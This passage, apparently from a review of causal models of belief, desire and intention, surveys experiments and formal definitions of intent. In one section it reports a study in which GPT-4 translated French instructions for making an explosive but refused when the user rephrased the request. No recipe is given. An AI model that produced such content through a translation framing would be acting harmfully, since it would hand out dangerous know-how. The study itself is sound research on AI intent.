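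Their example is a game in which Alice sees the colour of a rolled die and wins if she names the same colour. A plain network can record that she says "red" when the die is red and "blue" when it is blue. Suppose the rules change and she now wins by naming the other colour. Updating the network's description of her reward leaves the table for her choice unchanged, so the network wrongly predicts that she will keep matching the die.

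An influence diagram, which Jern and Kemp also call a decision network in their later work, adds utility variables, which represent what the agent gets, and decision variables, which represent her choices. Arrows into a decision variable show what she knows when she chooses. A policy, such as "take the action with the highest expected utility", supplies the decision variable's equation. When the rules of the game change, the same policy gives a new equation, and the diagram predicts that Alice will name the other colour.

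The same thing happens in the car sale. Suppose a new law fines a seller $8,000 if the buyer can prove that he knew about the fault. An unsold faulty car is worth nothing to him, and he expects the buyer to believe him. If she can prove it with probability q, lying is worth 5,000 − 8,000q dollars to him, so he should admit the fault when q is above 0.625. The equation in the table would still return "sound". If a decision variable replaces the equation and the fine is added to his utility, the model predicts that he admits the fault when q is above that threshold.

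A plain network could imitate this if the modeller added the fine as a cause of what the seller says and worked out his response to every possible fine in advance. The model of Baker and colleagues can be drawn as a Bayesian network, with the student's utilities among the causes of his actions and the whole planning calculation in one equation. A plain network can thus contain the results of choosing for a reason, but decision and utility variables let the modeller state the reason itself and derive those results instead of listing them. Neither kind of network has an arrow running backwards from the sale to the lie, because the seller is moved by his expectation of the sale, which comes later.

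Jern and Kemp tested whether people reason like this. A machine shows two different shapes out of three, and a player adds another, scoring points for each of the machine's shapes that differs from his. A card may cover both of the machine's shapes, one or neither. Fifteen students saw a record of another player's ten rounds and judged which card he had been using. A player trying to win is certain to pick a shape that differs from both of the machine's if he can see both, has a 1/2 chance if he can see one, and has a 1/3 chance if he can see neither. If his shape differs from both in the first round, an observer who assumes he plays to win should give 55% probability to the card that covers neither shape. The plain network had to learn from the record whether the shapes were related, so after one round it still gave the three cards equal probability.

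The correlation with the students' judgements was 0.95 for the influence diagram and 0.86 for the plain network. In a second version, the card decided which shapes counted for points, so the students had to infer what the player valued. The influence diagram's correlation was 0.92. The plain network could not infer the player's values at all, because it had no link between actions and utility. Both experiments were small, and the students had just played the game themselves. *A decision network account of reasoning about other people's choices* (Jern and Kemp, 2015) reported four more experiments, on predicting choices and on inferring goals and knowledge, and decision networks again did better than the alternatives.

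### Which belief gets the credit

The student who walks behind the building has thousands of beliefs, including that the Korean truck is in front of him and that he is on a campus. If you asked someone what the student was thinking, they would mention neither of these and would say he thought the Mexican truck was behind the building. Ying and colleagues studied what makes people choose one belief over another. Their 41 participants watched a player search boxes for the keys to a treasure, then ranked three statements about what the player believed.

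The researchers scored each statement in several ways. Accuracy is the probability that the statement is true, given what the player did. Informativity is how much it would tell a listener who could see the boxes but had inferred nothing from the player's moves. Causal relevance is based on interventions. A belief is necessary to the extent that the player would have acted differently if it were set to false, and sufficient to the extent that he would have acted the same way if it were set to true. The causal relevance score also depends on how probable the belief was beforehand. It is zero for any belief the player was certain to have, which rules out "he believes the Korean truck is in front of him".

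In the lunch example, a student is known to prefer Mexican food. If we set the probability he assigns to the Mexican truck being there to 0.1, he goes to look 4% of the time. If we set it to 0.9, he goes 91% of the time. His belief about the truck is therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for the walk.

Causal relevance had a correlation of 0.81 with people's average rankings, compared with 0.36 for accuracy and 0.43 for informativity. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68, and adding them to causal relevance raised its correlation only to 0.82. The researchers had chosen only plausible statements, so accuracy could explain less of the difference in rankings. They had also asked people which statements felt most natural "when you see the player's actions", which may have steered them towards beliefs that explain actions. In many of the scenarios, the rival scores ranked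 the same statement first.

### People who plan badly

All of these models assume that people act more or less rationally, but *Deviations of rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2020) starts from the finding that people's choices are often inconsistent with rational choice theory. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which act to choose and doesn't require anyone to calculate. This answers the objection that people don't calculate expected utilities, but it doesn't help when they choose the wrong act.

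Baker and colleagues reply that their model describes what observers assume about other people, and observers may overestimate how rational people are. They suggest that experiments on irrational choice surprise us because we expect people to be rational. They also think that people may plan well when walking towards food, an ancient problem, even if they plan badly with money. This reply defends the model as an account of observers, but it implies that observers will sometimes be wrong about what other people believe and want.

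Observers allow for some error. In the shape game, several students wrote that one odd round might have been a mistake, but the influence diagram with a perfect player did not allow for mistakes. The softmax rule allows for random mistakes but fits systematic ones badly. Baker and colleagues left out five of their 78 scenarios because the student in them took a detour that no belief or desire could justify. Ying and colleagues' model was inaccurate when a player checked a distant box before a nearer one, and they propose adding a planner with limited foresight.

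Such a repair makes actions less informative. In the lunch example, when a student stops at the Korean truck, the observer's probability that he prefers Mexican food falls from 50% to 35%. If he considers only the trucks he can see, he would have stopped there whichever food he preferred, so the probability stays at 50%.

If the observer has to learn the planning errors as well as the desires, very different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. A student who hates Mexican food, enjoys walking and reliably chooses the option he likes least would take exactly the same walks as a student who loves Mexican food and plans well. We reject the first explanation because we assume that people mostly pursue what they want, and no number of recorded walks could replace that assumption.

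Less absurd cases matter more to the car buyer. Of 20 faulty cars in her market, 16 have had an inspection. Suppose that 25% of sellers want only the sale, as before, and that 10% of sellers whose inspection found a fault misread the report and think the car is sound. Of the 16 sellers with an inspection, four say "sound" because they want the sale, and 1.2 of the 12 honest ones say it by mistake. The four sellers without an inspection also say "sound", so 9.2 of the 20 faulty cars are sold as sound. Only 3.6 of those sellers lied, because 10% of the four who want only the sale misread the report too. The probability that her own seller lied is therefore 3.6/9.2, or 39%.

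Suppose instead that nobody misreads a report and that 32.5% of sellers want only the sale. Then 5.2 of the 16 lie, and again 9.2 faulty cars in 20 are sold as sound, but this time the probability that her seller lied is 57%. A record of every inspection, statement and fault would look the same in both markets.

She could separate lies from honest mistakes by finding sellers whose desires she already knows. Suppose a mechanic asks sellers about their reports, and they have every reason to tell the truth. Those who misread their reports will still say "sound", and she can count them. To use that count, she has to assume that sellers misread reports just as often when $5,000 is at stake. Sellers hoping for a sale may read less carefully. Her count would then be too low, and she would take some honest mistakes for lies.

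## Do people treat beliefs and desires as causes they can change?

The people who rated Baker and colleagues' animated students only watched them, and people can often predict what someone will do without knowing why. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) describes an office worker who saw a food truck in the north lot in the morning and doesn't know that it has since moved to the south lot. A colleague can predict that he will go north at lunchtime if she has noticed that he always goes to the last place he saw the truck. Her rule doesn't involve beliefs or causes. A child could pass the false-belief task by using the same rule to predict that Sally will go to the basket.

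The rule is no help if the colleague wants to get him to the south lot. Suppose he leaves by the south door on exactly those days when he thinks the truck is in the south lot, which is half of all days. Then

P(south lot | south door) = 1, but P(south lot | do(south door)) = 0.5.

His choice of door predicts where he goes but doesn't cause it. If she talks him into using the south door today, he will walk out and turn north, because he still thinks the truck is there. To change where he goes, she has to change his belief, for example by getting him to look out of the south window.

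She can also influence him with something that predicts very little. If she wants to keep the truck secret from another workmate, she can pretend that somebody is giving away T-shirts in the south lot, as long as only the first man wants one. Past correlations would not suggest this plan, because T-shirts have never predicted food trucks. She finds it by working out that his new belief, combined with his desire for a T-shirt, will lead him to go south.

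Ho and colleagues conclude that planning to change someone's mind requires a causal model, but predicting their behaviour does not. Habit can sometimes replace planning. If a phrase has always made a friend smile, a person can keep using it without knowing why it works. Ho and colleagues expect habits and learned correlations to cover much of daily life, so the best test of whether people use a causal model is a new problem for which they have not formed a habit.

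### Two changes to start an action, one to stop it

Suppose people think that somebody acts only if she has both a relevant belief and a relevant desire. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the equation is

Act = min(Belief, Desire),

which is the equation for the fire in wet wood. If both causes are absent, an outsider has to supply both to make her act. If both are present, he can stop her by removing either one. For example, a seller who wants a passer-by to buy his car must make her want a car and make her think that his is sound. A rival dealer can stop the sale by telling her about a fault, or by selling her another car first.

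The predictions depend on the equation relating belief and desire to action. If either belief or desire were enough, starting an action would take one change and stopping it would take two. If only desire mattered, changing it would be enough to start or stop the action.

The prediction is weaker when attempts to change a mind can fail. Suppose each attempt works 80% of the time, independently of the other. To start an action, one attempt is useless and two succeed 64% of the time. To stop an action, one attempt succeeds 80% of the time and two succeed 96% of the time. The second attempt therefore adds 64 percentage points when the goal is to start an action and 16 when the goal is to stop one. People who find the second attempt easy may make it in both cases, so we should expect them to choose two changes more often when they want to start an action, but sometimes also when they want to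 stop one.

In *How to Change a Mind*, Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024) used animated stories to test whether people treat beliefs and desires as causes they can change. In one story, a monkey likes grapes but loves bananas. When the goal is to get the monkey to a chair, the story starts with bananas in a basket somewhere else. Putting grapes on the chair makes the monkey believe there are grapes there, and taking the bananas away makes it want the grapes. When the goal is to get the monkey off the chair, the story starts with grapes on it. Removing the grapes changes what the monkey believes, and putting bananas in the basket changes what it wants. Two puppets give advice. Bert always recommends changing both the belief and the desire, while Ernie always recommends changing only one, sometimes the belief and sometimes the desire. Participants choose whose advice to follow.

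The first experiment had 80 adults and the second had 84 children in two age groups. The table shows how often they followed Bert and made both changes.

| Group | To start an action | To stop an action | To stop, when Ernie would change only the belief | To stop, when Ernie would change only the desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 adults | 89% | 53% | 64% | 42% |
| 42 children aged 8 to 10 | 94% | 63% | 82% | 45% |
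| 42 children aged 5 to 7 | 78% | 74% | 83% | 62% |

Adults and older children chose to change both the belief and the desire much more often to start an action than to stop one. For the younger children, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Most children that age pass the false-belief task, so predicting what Sally will do seems easier than choosing how to change it.

The third experiment tested whether the younger children had trouble comparing two plans. Another 42 children aged 5 to 7 heard a single plan from Ernie and said whether it would work. They correctly thought that one change was more likely to stop an action than to start one. But they did not think that two changes were more likely to start an action than one change was. Wu and colleagues suspect that children of this age struggle to imagine a belief and a desire changing at the same time.

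Wu and colleagues point out that the two kinds of change were not equally strong. Bananas in the basket give the monkey somewhere else to go, while an empty chair only gives it less reason to stay. This may explain why every group trusted a change in desire more than a change in belief. The change in desire also worked by giving the monkey information about the bananas. The monkey preferred bananas to grapes throughout, so in a model like Baker and colleagues', the monkey's utilities would stay the same and only its beliefs would change.

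A simpler explanation also fits the stories. The monkey always knows which snacks are where, so its beliefs never differ from the facts. Someone who assumes that the monkey goes to the best food available would choose the same plans without thinking about its mind. She would still be reasoning about causes, but those causes would be the snacks, not the monkey's mental states. A story in which someone moves the grapes while the monkey is away would distinguish the two explanations.

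### What people think causes what

The monkey stories limit the relevant causes to one belief and one desire. In *Adults hold two parallel causal frameworks for reasoning about people's minds*, Outa and Liu (2025) asked more broadly which kinds of event people think can cause which others. They used 15 events, made up of five mental events (such as seeing, remembering and choosing what to do), five actions (such as kicking something and taking a walk) and five bodily events (such as getting tired and feeling scared).

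Fifty American adults did two tasks with 15 events. In the first, they arranged the events on a canvas, placing similar ones close together. In the second, they used a slider to rate whether one event could make somebody experience another. Each event can be a cause of the other 14, which gives 210 ordered pairs. The order matters because jumping up and down can make someone tired, but being tired rarely makes someone jump up and down.

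The two tasks gave different structures. The arrangements on the canvas largely followed the three groups, although nobody had told participants about them. The causal ratings linked items in different groups, and none of the groupings that Outa and Liu tried could explain these ratings. Participants also agreed with each other more about causes than about similarity.

Outa and Liu report the causal ratings as distances between 0 and 1, where a lower number means that people thought the first event was more likely to cause the second. The average distance was 0.32 from mental events to actions and 0.41 from actions to mental events, so people thought mental events were somewhat more likely to cause actions than the reverse. The gap was much larger between different kinds of mental events, with a distance of 0.15 from seeing or hearing to deciding, thinking or remembering, and 0.48 in the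 other direction. This matches the order in Baker and colleagues' model, where a percept changes a belief.

Many participants also accepted arrows from actions to mental events. For example, seeing something can make a person go for a walk, and the walk can make her see something else. An ordinary SCM cannot have arrows both ways between the same two variables, so it needs separate variables for what she saw before and after the walk. The ratings don't show whether people make this distinction.

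A second study tested whether people use these causal beliefs to make plans. Some of the 99 participants had to choose whether to make somebody tired by making them jump up and down or by scaring them. Others heard about a creature that can get tired and had to guess whether it could also jump or feel scared. Across 15 such problems, the planners chose the more causal option 60% of the time, and the guessers 15%. So people can use the same events differently when they are trying to change something than when they are guessing what goes together.

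### Changing a mind in conversation

Influencing someone in real life involves more than choosing between two puppets. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a persuasion game called MindGames, and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used it in three experiments. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as public trust, so there are nine facts about their effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. Learning two of the four would lead the target to prefer the persuader's proposal, while learning the other two would make a different proposal more attractive.

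The persuader therefore has to reveal the first pair and hold back the second, and the rules forbid lying. A persuader who picks facts at random wins at most 7.5% of the time. In half the conditions, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the other half, these mental states are hidden, so the persuader has to ask about them, predict how each fact would affect the target's choice, and decide what to reveal.

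In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing, and chose whatever best fitted its assigned values. In the second, the target was a person acting on assigned values, and in the third, a person acting on their own values. The persuaders were either people or o3, a language model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

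| Target | People, hidden | People, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| Person with own values | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

When the program's mental states were hidden, people asked 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that people were finding out what the program thought before deciding what to tell it. They are more cautious about why o3 failed. It may lack a causal model of minds, but it may also have been bad at planning over several steps or at dealing with an uncooperative partner.

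People asked human targets far fewer questions, 1.6 per game in the second experiment and 1.3 in the third. In the hidden games of the second experiment, people persuaded 34% of their human targets, but Moore and colleagues calculated that the same facts would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. People must have won most of these games some other way, perhaps by using familiar arguments or because their targets were happy to go along. Moore and colleagues conclude that people can plan with a causal model of other minds but seldom rely on it in natural persuasion.

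The 2% figure probably understates how much planning there was. If two proposals were equally good, the program always kept its first choice, while a person might switch as a favour to the persuader. Human targets also volunteered information, so persuaders had less need to ask questions. The samples are small because Moore and colleagues dropped games in which the target's first choice didn't match the target's values, which removed 182 of the 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of the 422 in the third. The 94% for o3 comes from 18 games.

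The evidence that people can plan in this way also has a weakness. People did no better against the program when they could see its beliefs and values than when they had to ask. Someone with a good causal model of the program should benefit from seeing them, so many participants probably had trouble with the last step, working out which facts would change the program's choice. Moore and colleagues also found that some participants never persuaded the program, while others did so every time.

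### A quicker way to track beliefs

People may avoid reasoning about beliefs because it is slow. *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (Low, Apperly and colleagues, 2016) argues that humans have two systems for it. The flexible system develops late, takes effort and represents beliefs in full. The efficient system is fast and largely automatic, and tracks only "belief-like states", which record that a person has encountered an object in a certain place. These states are enough to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. They don't include how the person thinks of the object, so they can't represent the mistaken belief that one object is two.

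This gap makes the theory testable, because the fast system should fail whenever a belief about identity matters. In one study that Low and colleagues describe, a robot is red on one side and blue on the other. An onlooker sees it go into a second box showing one colour and come back to the first box showing the other. He should conclude that there are two robots and that one is still in the second box. Most adults said so when asked, but they looked at the first box, where the only robot was. In another study, adults were slower to count the dots they could see on a wall when a figure in the picture could see fewer of them. This interference did not appear when the task was about whether a numeral looks like a 6 or a 9 from the other side.

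The rival view is that people have a single system from infancy, and three-year-olds fail the standard task because they can't yet suppress their own knowledge. Low and colleagues reply that three-year-olds do no better on versions that don't require them to choose between answers, but the finding that young children pass when they needn't set aside what they know supports the rival view. The evidence from infants is also less secure than it was in 2016. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a study by many laboratories, found that 703 adults moved their eyes differently when watching somebody who knew something than when watching somebody who didn't, but found no such difference in 521 toddlers. The case for a fast system is therefore stronger for adults than for infants.

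The difference between the systems could affect whom the car buyer blames. Suppose the seller has read a report about a faulty car but doesn't realise it is the one he is selling. A belief-like state would link him to the car and its fault, so he would seem to be lying when he calls the car "sound". A full belief variable can represent that he knows about the fault in the reported car but doesn't know that he is selling that car. If the buyer reacts before thinking it through, she may take an honest mistake for a lie.

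### One fact changes many beliefs

A remark in conversation usually changes more than one variable, unlike an intervention in an SCM. Wu and colleagues give the example of telling a friend that there is an ice cream truck in the park. He learns where to get ice cream, and he may also start to want some. If he then goes to the park, we can't tell from that alone which change was needed.

A single fact about a car can change what the buyer thinks about other things. Suppose the seller has told her that two cars are sound. Their faults are independent, but his goal is the same for both cars, and so is his habit of having cars inspected or not. Before she learns more, she should think the second car has a probability of about 0.9 of being sound, so she would buy it. An intervention that set only her belief about the first car to "faulty" would not change that 0.9.

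Now a mechanic shows her the fault in the first car. A seller who has his cars inspected and wants her to know the truth would have warned her, so she can rule him out. Every other kind of seller in the example says "sound" about every car. So his word is no evidence about the second car, and the probability that it is sound falls to the base rate of 0.8, below the 5/6 she requires to buy. She refuses both cars, although the mechanic told her about only one. An experimenter who wanted to change only her belief about the first car would have to stop her from drawing any conclusion about the seller.

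## Is an intention a variable or a fact about how the agent would have chosen?

If the car seller's intention was a state of mind that made him say "sound", the graph of the sale needs another variable, with arrows into it from his belief K and his goal G and an arrow from it to his statement S. But his intention might instead be a fact about how he chose. On this view, he spoke in order to get the sale if he would have had no reason to speak had the sale already been certain. His beliefs and wants already determine that fact, so the graph would need no new variable.

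### Intentions as causes

Donald Davidson held that reasons are causes. On his view, an event is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs and desires jointly caused it (Quillien and German, 2021, *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*). Older theories required only that the agent have a suitable belief and desire. But a basketball player can want to win, believe that a foul would help, and still foul someone by accident. Many later theories therefore added a step in which the belief and desire produce an intention, which then leads to the act.

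Another philosopher, Michael Bratman, described an intention as a partial plan that the agent is committed to and that shapes his later decisions. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) adopt this idea in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. Someone who decides on Monday to sell his car on Friday doesn't weigh the question again every morning. He cleans the car and starts looking for another one. Because his plan lasts for days and has effects along the way, it seems that a causal model should represent it with a variable.

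Psychologists have also asked what causal model ordinary people use when they call an act intentional. In a well-known experiment, people hear about a CEO who adopts a new policy without caring how it affects the environment. They say he harmed the environment intentionally if the policy harms it, but not that he helped it intentionally if the policy helps it. Sloman, Fernbach and Ewing, in *A Causal Model of Intentionality Judgment* (2012), explain this asymmetry with a Bayesian network that links types of mental states, actions and consequences. An observer can infer the desire behind an action from the action itself or from the person's character. The network implies that people infer desires from actions only when they know the person's main goal, and three experiments supported this. The model fitted people's judgements reasonably well without any free parameters. This evidence is about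 how observers think, and it leaves open whether the agent has a separate state of intending.

### Intentions without a variable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) adds probability and utility to a causal model and defines intention in terms of them. The agent assigns probabilities to causal settings, as in Chockler and Halpern's account of blame, and a utility to every way the world could turn out. A causal setting is a causal model together with values for its background variables, so the agent can be unsure about the equations as well as the facts.

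He intends an action if he had an alternative and expected no alternative to do better. For outcomes, the rough idea is that he would not have acted if acting had made no difference to them. More exactly, let EU(a) be the expected utility of action a, and let Z be a set of variables. He intends to affect the variables in Z by doing a if

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with Z as it would be under a)

for some alternative action a′, and if no smaller set contained in Z satisfies the inequality. Once Z is certain to turn out as it would have under a, he has no further motive to do a.

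The seller who knows about the fault and wants only the sale gets $5,000 if the car sells, and an unsold faulty car is worth nothing to him. Saying "sound" is therefore worth $5,000 to him. The table shows what his alternative, saying "faulty", is worth to him when we make different outcomes certain.

| What is certain even if he says "faulty" | What happens | Worth to him | Does he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
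| Nothing | She refuses | $0 | |
| She gives the car a 0.9 chance of being sound | She buys | $5,000 | Yes |
| She buys | She buys | $5,000 | Yes |
| She loses $5,000 | She refuses and loses the money some other way | $0 | No |

The seller intends the buyer to believe him and to buy, because if either outcome were certain, honesty would be just as profitable as lying. He doesn't intend her loss, because even if a thief were going to take $5,000 from her anyway, he would still have to lie to get paid.

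An honest seller who has not had the car inspected can use the same word with a different intention. Suppose he gives the car a 0.8 chance of being sound and wants the buyer's estimate to be as close to his as possible. Saying "sound" puts her estimate at 0.9, which is 0.1 from his, and saying "faulty" puts it at 0, which is 0.8 from his. If her estimate were certain to be 0.9 whatever he said, "faulty" would do no worse than "sound", so he intends her to have that estimate. If only the sale were certain, saying "faulty" would still put her estimate 0.8 from his, so he doesn't intend the sale.

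What an agent is judged to intend also depends on which alternatives the modeller considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs with the same pay. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents. He takes the first. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

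### Which outcome, and when

Someone can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer. He intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, he did not intend the death. Under their definition, an agent intends to bring about a particular value if he intends to affect the variable, he thinks the value possible, and no other value he thinks possible has a higher expected utility.

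*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simpler definition, in which an agent intends to cause an outcome with his action if another action would be just as good for him were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the payment, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurers were going to pay anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

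This version fails when someone acts for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth $40 to her and the gift costs $60, so giving leaves her $60 better off. If she kept her money and got one of the benefits anyway, she would be only $40 better off, so none of the three passes the test alone. With any two she would be $80 better off, so any two pass together. Ward and colleagues therefore let an outcome count if it belongs to a set that passes the test and has no smaller subset that passes. All three benefits qualify. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, does not, because any set that passes with the newsletter also passes without it.

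The definition needs another refinement to handle chance. Suppose one potential buyer in ten is a film company that will pay $6,000 for the faulty car whatever the seller says, while the others pay $5,000 if they hear "sound" and nothing if they hear "faulty". The seller can't tell them apart. Saying "sound" is worth 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 6,000 = $5,100 to him, and saying "faulty" is worth $600. Guaranteeing that ordinary buyers pay whatever he says would add $4,500 to the value of saying "faulty", which is enough to close the gap. Ward and colleagues use the smallest set of circumstances that closes the gap, so the seller intentionally causes the ordinary buyers to pay but not the film company.

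The earlier definition wrongly implies that the seller intends to bring about the film company's $6,000 payment, because it is the best payment he thinks possible, even though he can't influence it. It also implies that he doesn't intend to get the $5,000 that was his reason for lying. Ward and colleagues found this fault by considering an algorithm that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. Its best possible outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a related problem, conceding that a person who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but doesn't intend to.

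Ward and colleagues also prove that the graph alone can rule out some intentions. An agent with one decision can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from his decision to the outcome and on to his utility. Conversely, for any graph with such a chain, some choice of equations and probabilities makes him intend the outcome. In the car sale, arrows lead from the seller's words to the buyer's belief, then to her purchase and his payment. Her loss also depends on his words, but no arrow leads from the loss to his utility, so he cannot intend it whatever the prices or probabilities. Modelling a seller with a grudge against her would require adding that arrow.

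An observer may not know what an agent believes or wants, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test, in which the observer fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent behaves differently. This version agrees with the original definition if the agent would choose optimally after any intervention and changes its behaviour only to do strictly better. They tried the test on GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues point out that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. The mechanic's remark about the buyer's first car caused the same difficulty, because it changed more than the belief it was about.

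### Side effects he could see coming

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, tests counterfactual definitions of intent on a standard legal example. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone aboard. The payout gives him 100 units of utility, minus some amount for the deaths, while going shopping instead would give him 1. If the people aboard were going to die anyway, he would still choose the bomb, because he prefers 100 to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that he didn't intend to kill them.

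English law allows a jury to find that a man who plants a bomb to collect money intended the deaths it causes, if death was a virtual certainty and he knew it. Ashton turns this into a condition for what lawyers call oblique intent. Someone who intends one outcome obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above some threshold, either given his action or given that he gets what he intended. The second possibility matters if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the deaths are then unlikely overall but certain if he collects the money. With a threshold of 0.95, a lying car seller who is sure the buyer will suffer a loss if she buys obliquely intends that loss, but a seller who gives the fault a probability of 0.2 does not.

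Ashton also objects that the earlier test needs utilities for situations that make no sense, such as a payout without an explosion. The table above includes such a situation, in which the buyer pays $5,000 for a car even though the seller has just told her it is faulty.

Everyday speech seems closer to the law than to the counterfactual test. Quillien and German propose that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it to happen or not to happen. Suppose the lying seller minds each dollar the buyer loses as much as losing w dollars himself. He lies if 5,000 is greater than 5,000w, which is true when w is below 1, so her loss depended on how much he minded it. By this standard he caused her loss intentionally, although it was neither his goal nor his means. Quillien and German found that people's judgements of what caused a side effect are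 lopsided in the same way as their judgements about the CEO.

Whether something is a side effect can also depend on which variables the modeller chooses. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track that loops back to the main one. The trolley will kill a man on the side track, and the five survive only because hitting him stops it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and they think the single variable suits an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

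### Fitting the definition to moral judgements

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested an earlier definition of this kind on people. They represent the choice as an influence diagram, find the best policy, and then remove outcomes from the diagram. The agent intends the smallest sets of outcomes whose removal would change the best policy. An observer who doesn't know the agent's desires infers them from the action by inverse planning, then works out which intentions follow from those desires.

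In the experiment, 100 people recruited online read about Hank, who diverts a trolley from one track to another. Each track held one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations. Participants said whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to spare those on the main track. The model predicted their permissibility judgments by giving a weight of 0.8 to whether Hank intended harm and 0.2 to the number of lives saved minus lives lost.

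The model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.97 using five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 using three. When Hank turned the trolley from one stranger towards two, people often concluded that he wanted to kill the two. When the one was his brother, they mostly concluded that he valued his brother more. For every combination, they thought he was more likely to have acted to save than to kill.

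The high correlation supports the definition less than it seems to. All 11 combinations use the simple side track, where an agent with ordinary desires never needs anyone to die, so the differences between people's answers came mostly from their doubts about what Hank wanted. Only the loop track tests whether people distinguish means from side effects as the definition does. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite earlier findings that people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop track than on the side track. These findings fit the model but don't test its numerical predictions.

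### Slips and bad choices

Davidson described a climber holding a rope from which his companion is hanging. The climber wants to save himself and realises that he could do so by letting go, and this upsets him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

A separate variable for intention works for the climber, because he never decided to let go. It doesn't work for an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, as do Ward and colleagues. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. His plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis intended to kill his uncle, and that intention caused the death, but he didn't kill him intentionally. Davidson added that the causation must happen "in the right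 way" and left it to empirical research to find out what that way is.

Quillien and German say that, in the everyday concept of doing something intentionally, a person's beliefs and attitudes must cause the outcome in the usual way, by leading to a decision that then causes it. In one of their examples, a king's advisers learn from a brain sensor that he wants a bridge and build one without asking him. His wish caused the bridge to be built, but not through any decision of his, so he didn't build it intentionally. In a causal model, this condition specifies which arrows the effect must pass through.

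The counterfactual definitions handle Louis's case correctly, because he believes the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people and would rather not hit the pedestrian. A seller who has read a report on a faulty car without realising that the car is his own makes the same kind of mistake.

The climber is a harder case for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. If he had been sure to survive with his hands closed, holding on would have been at least as good as letting go, so the inequality alone implies that he let go in order to survive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that he had no alternative at the moment his grip failed, so there was no choice to evaluate. That is plausible, but the modeller has to know that he had no alternative before applying the definition. The behavioural test doesn't help either. If a second rope had held his companion, the climber would never have had the terrible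 thought and wouldn't have slipped, so his behaviour changes just as it would if he had let go deliberately. To distinguish the slip from a choice, a model needs variables for the steps between the thought and the opening of his hand.

Both counterfactual definitions have a different problem when the agent chooses badly. Under the law that fines a seller $8,000 if the buyer can prove he knew about the fault, a 0.7 probability of proof makes lying worth 5,000 − 5,600 = −$600, while admitting the fault is worth $0. A seller who knows this might still get flustered and lie. Honesty is already the better option without any guarantee, so the smallest set that satisfies the inequality is empty. Both definitions then imply that he intends no outcome, although he plainly lied to sell the car.

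If he had only underestimated the risk, the definitions would work, because they use his own probabilities. If he had put the risk at 0.5, he would have expected to gain $1,000 by lying. But under the softmax rule in Baker and colleagues' model, people sometimes choose the option they expect to be worse, and by these definitions none of those choices would have an intended outcome. Treating intentions as causes avoids this problem, because a desire can cause a choice that serves it badly.

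### Moving the beliefs inside

The counterfactual definitions do not treat the seller's beliefs as variables in the causal model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent them as a probability distribution over causal settings, and Ward and colleagues treat the whole influence diagram as the agent's subjective model. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which adapts the earlier definition to models with several agents, notes that it arguably makes sense to judge an agent's intent only relative to that agent's own beliefs.

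Keeping beliefs outside the causal model makes them easy to replace. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings. To judge how blameworthy he is, they use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. A judge could treat a seller who never opened his inspection report in the same way. But with beliefs outside the model, no arrow leads from the inspection to the seller's beliefs, so the model can't show how an inspection would have changed his intention.

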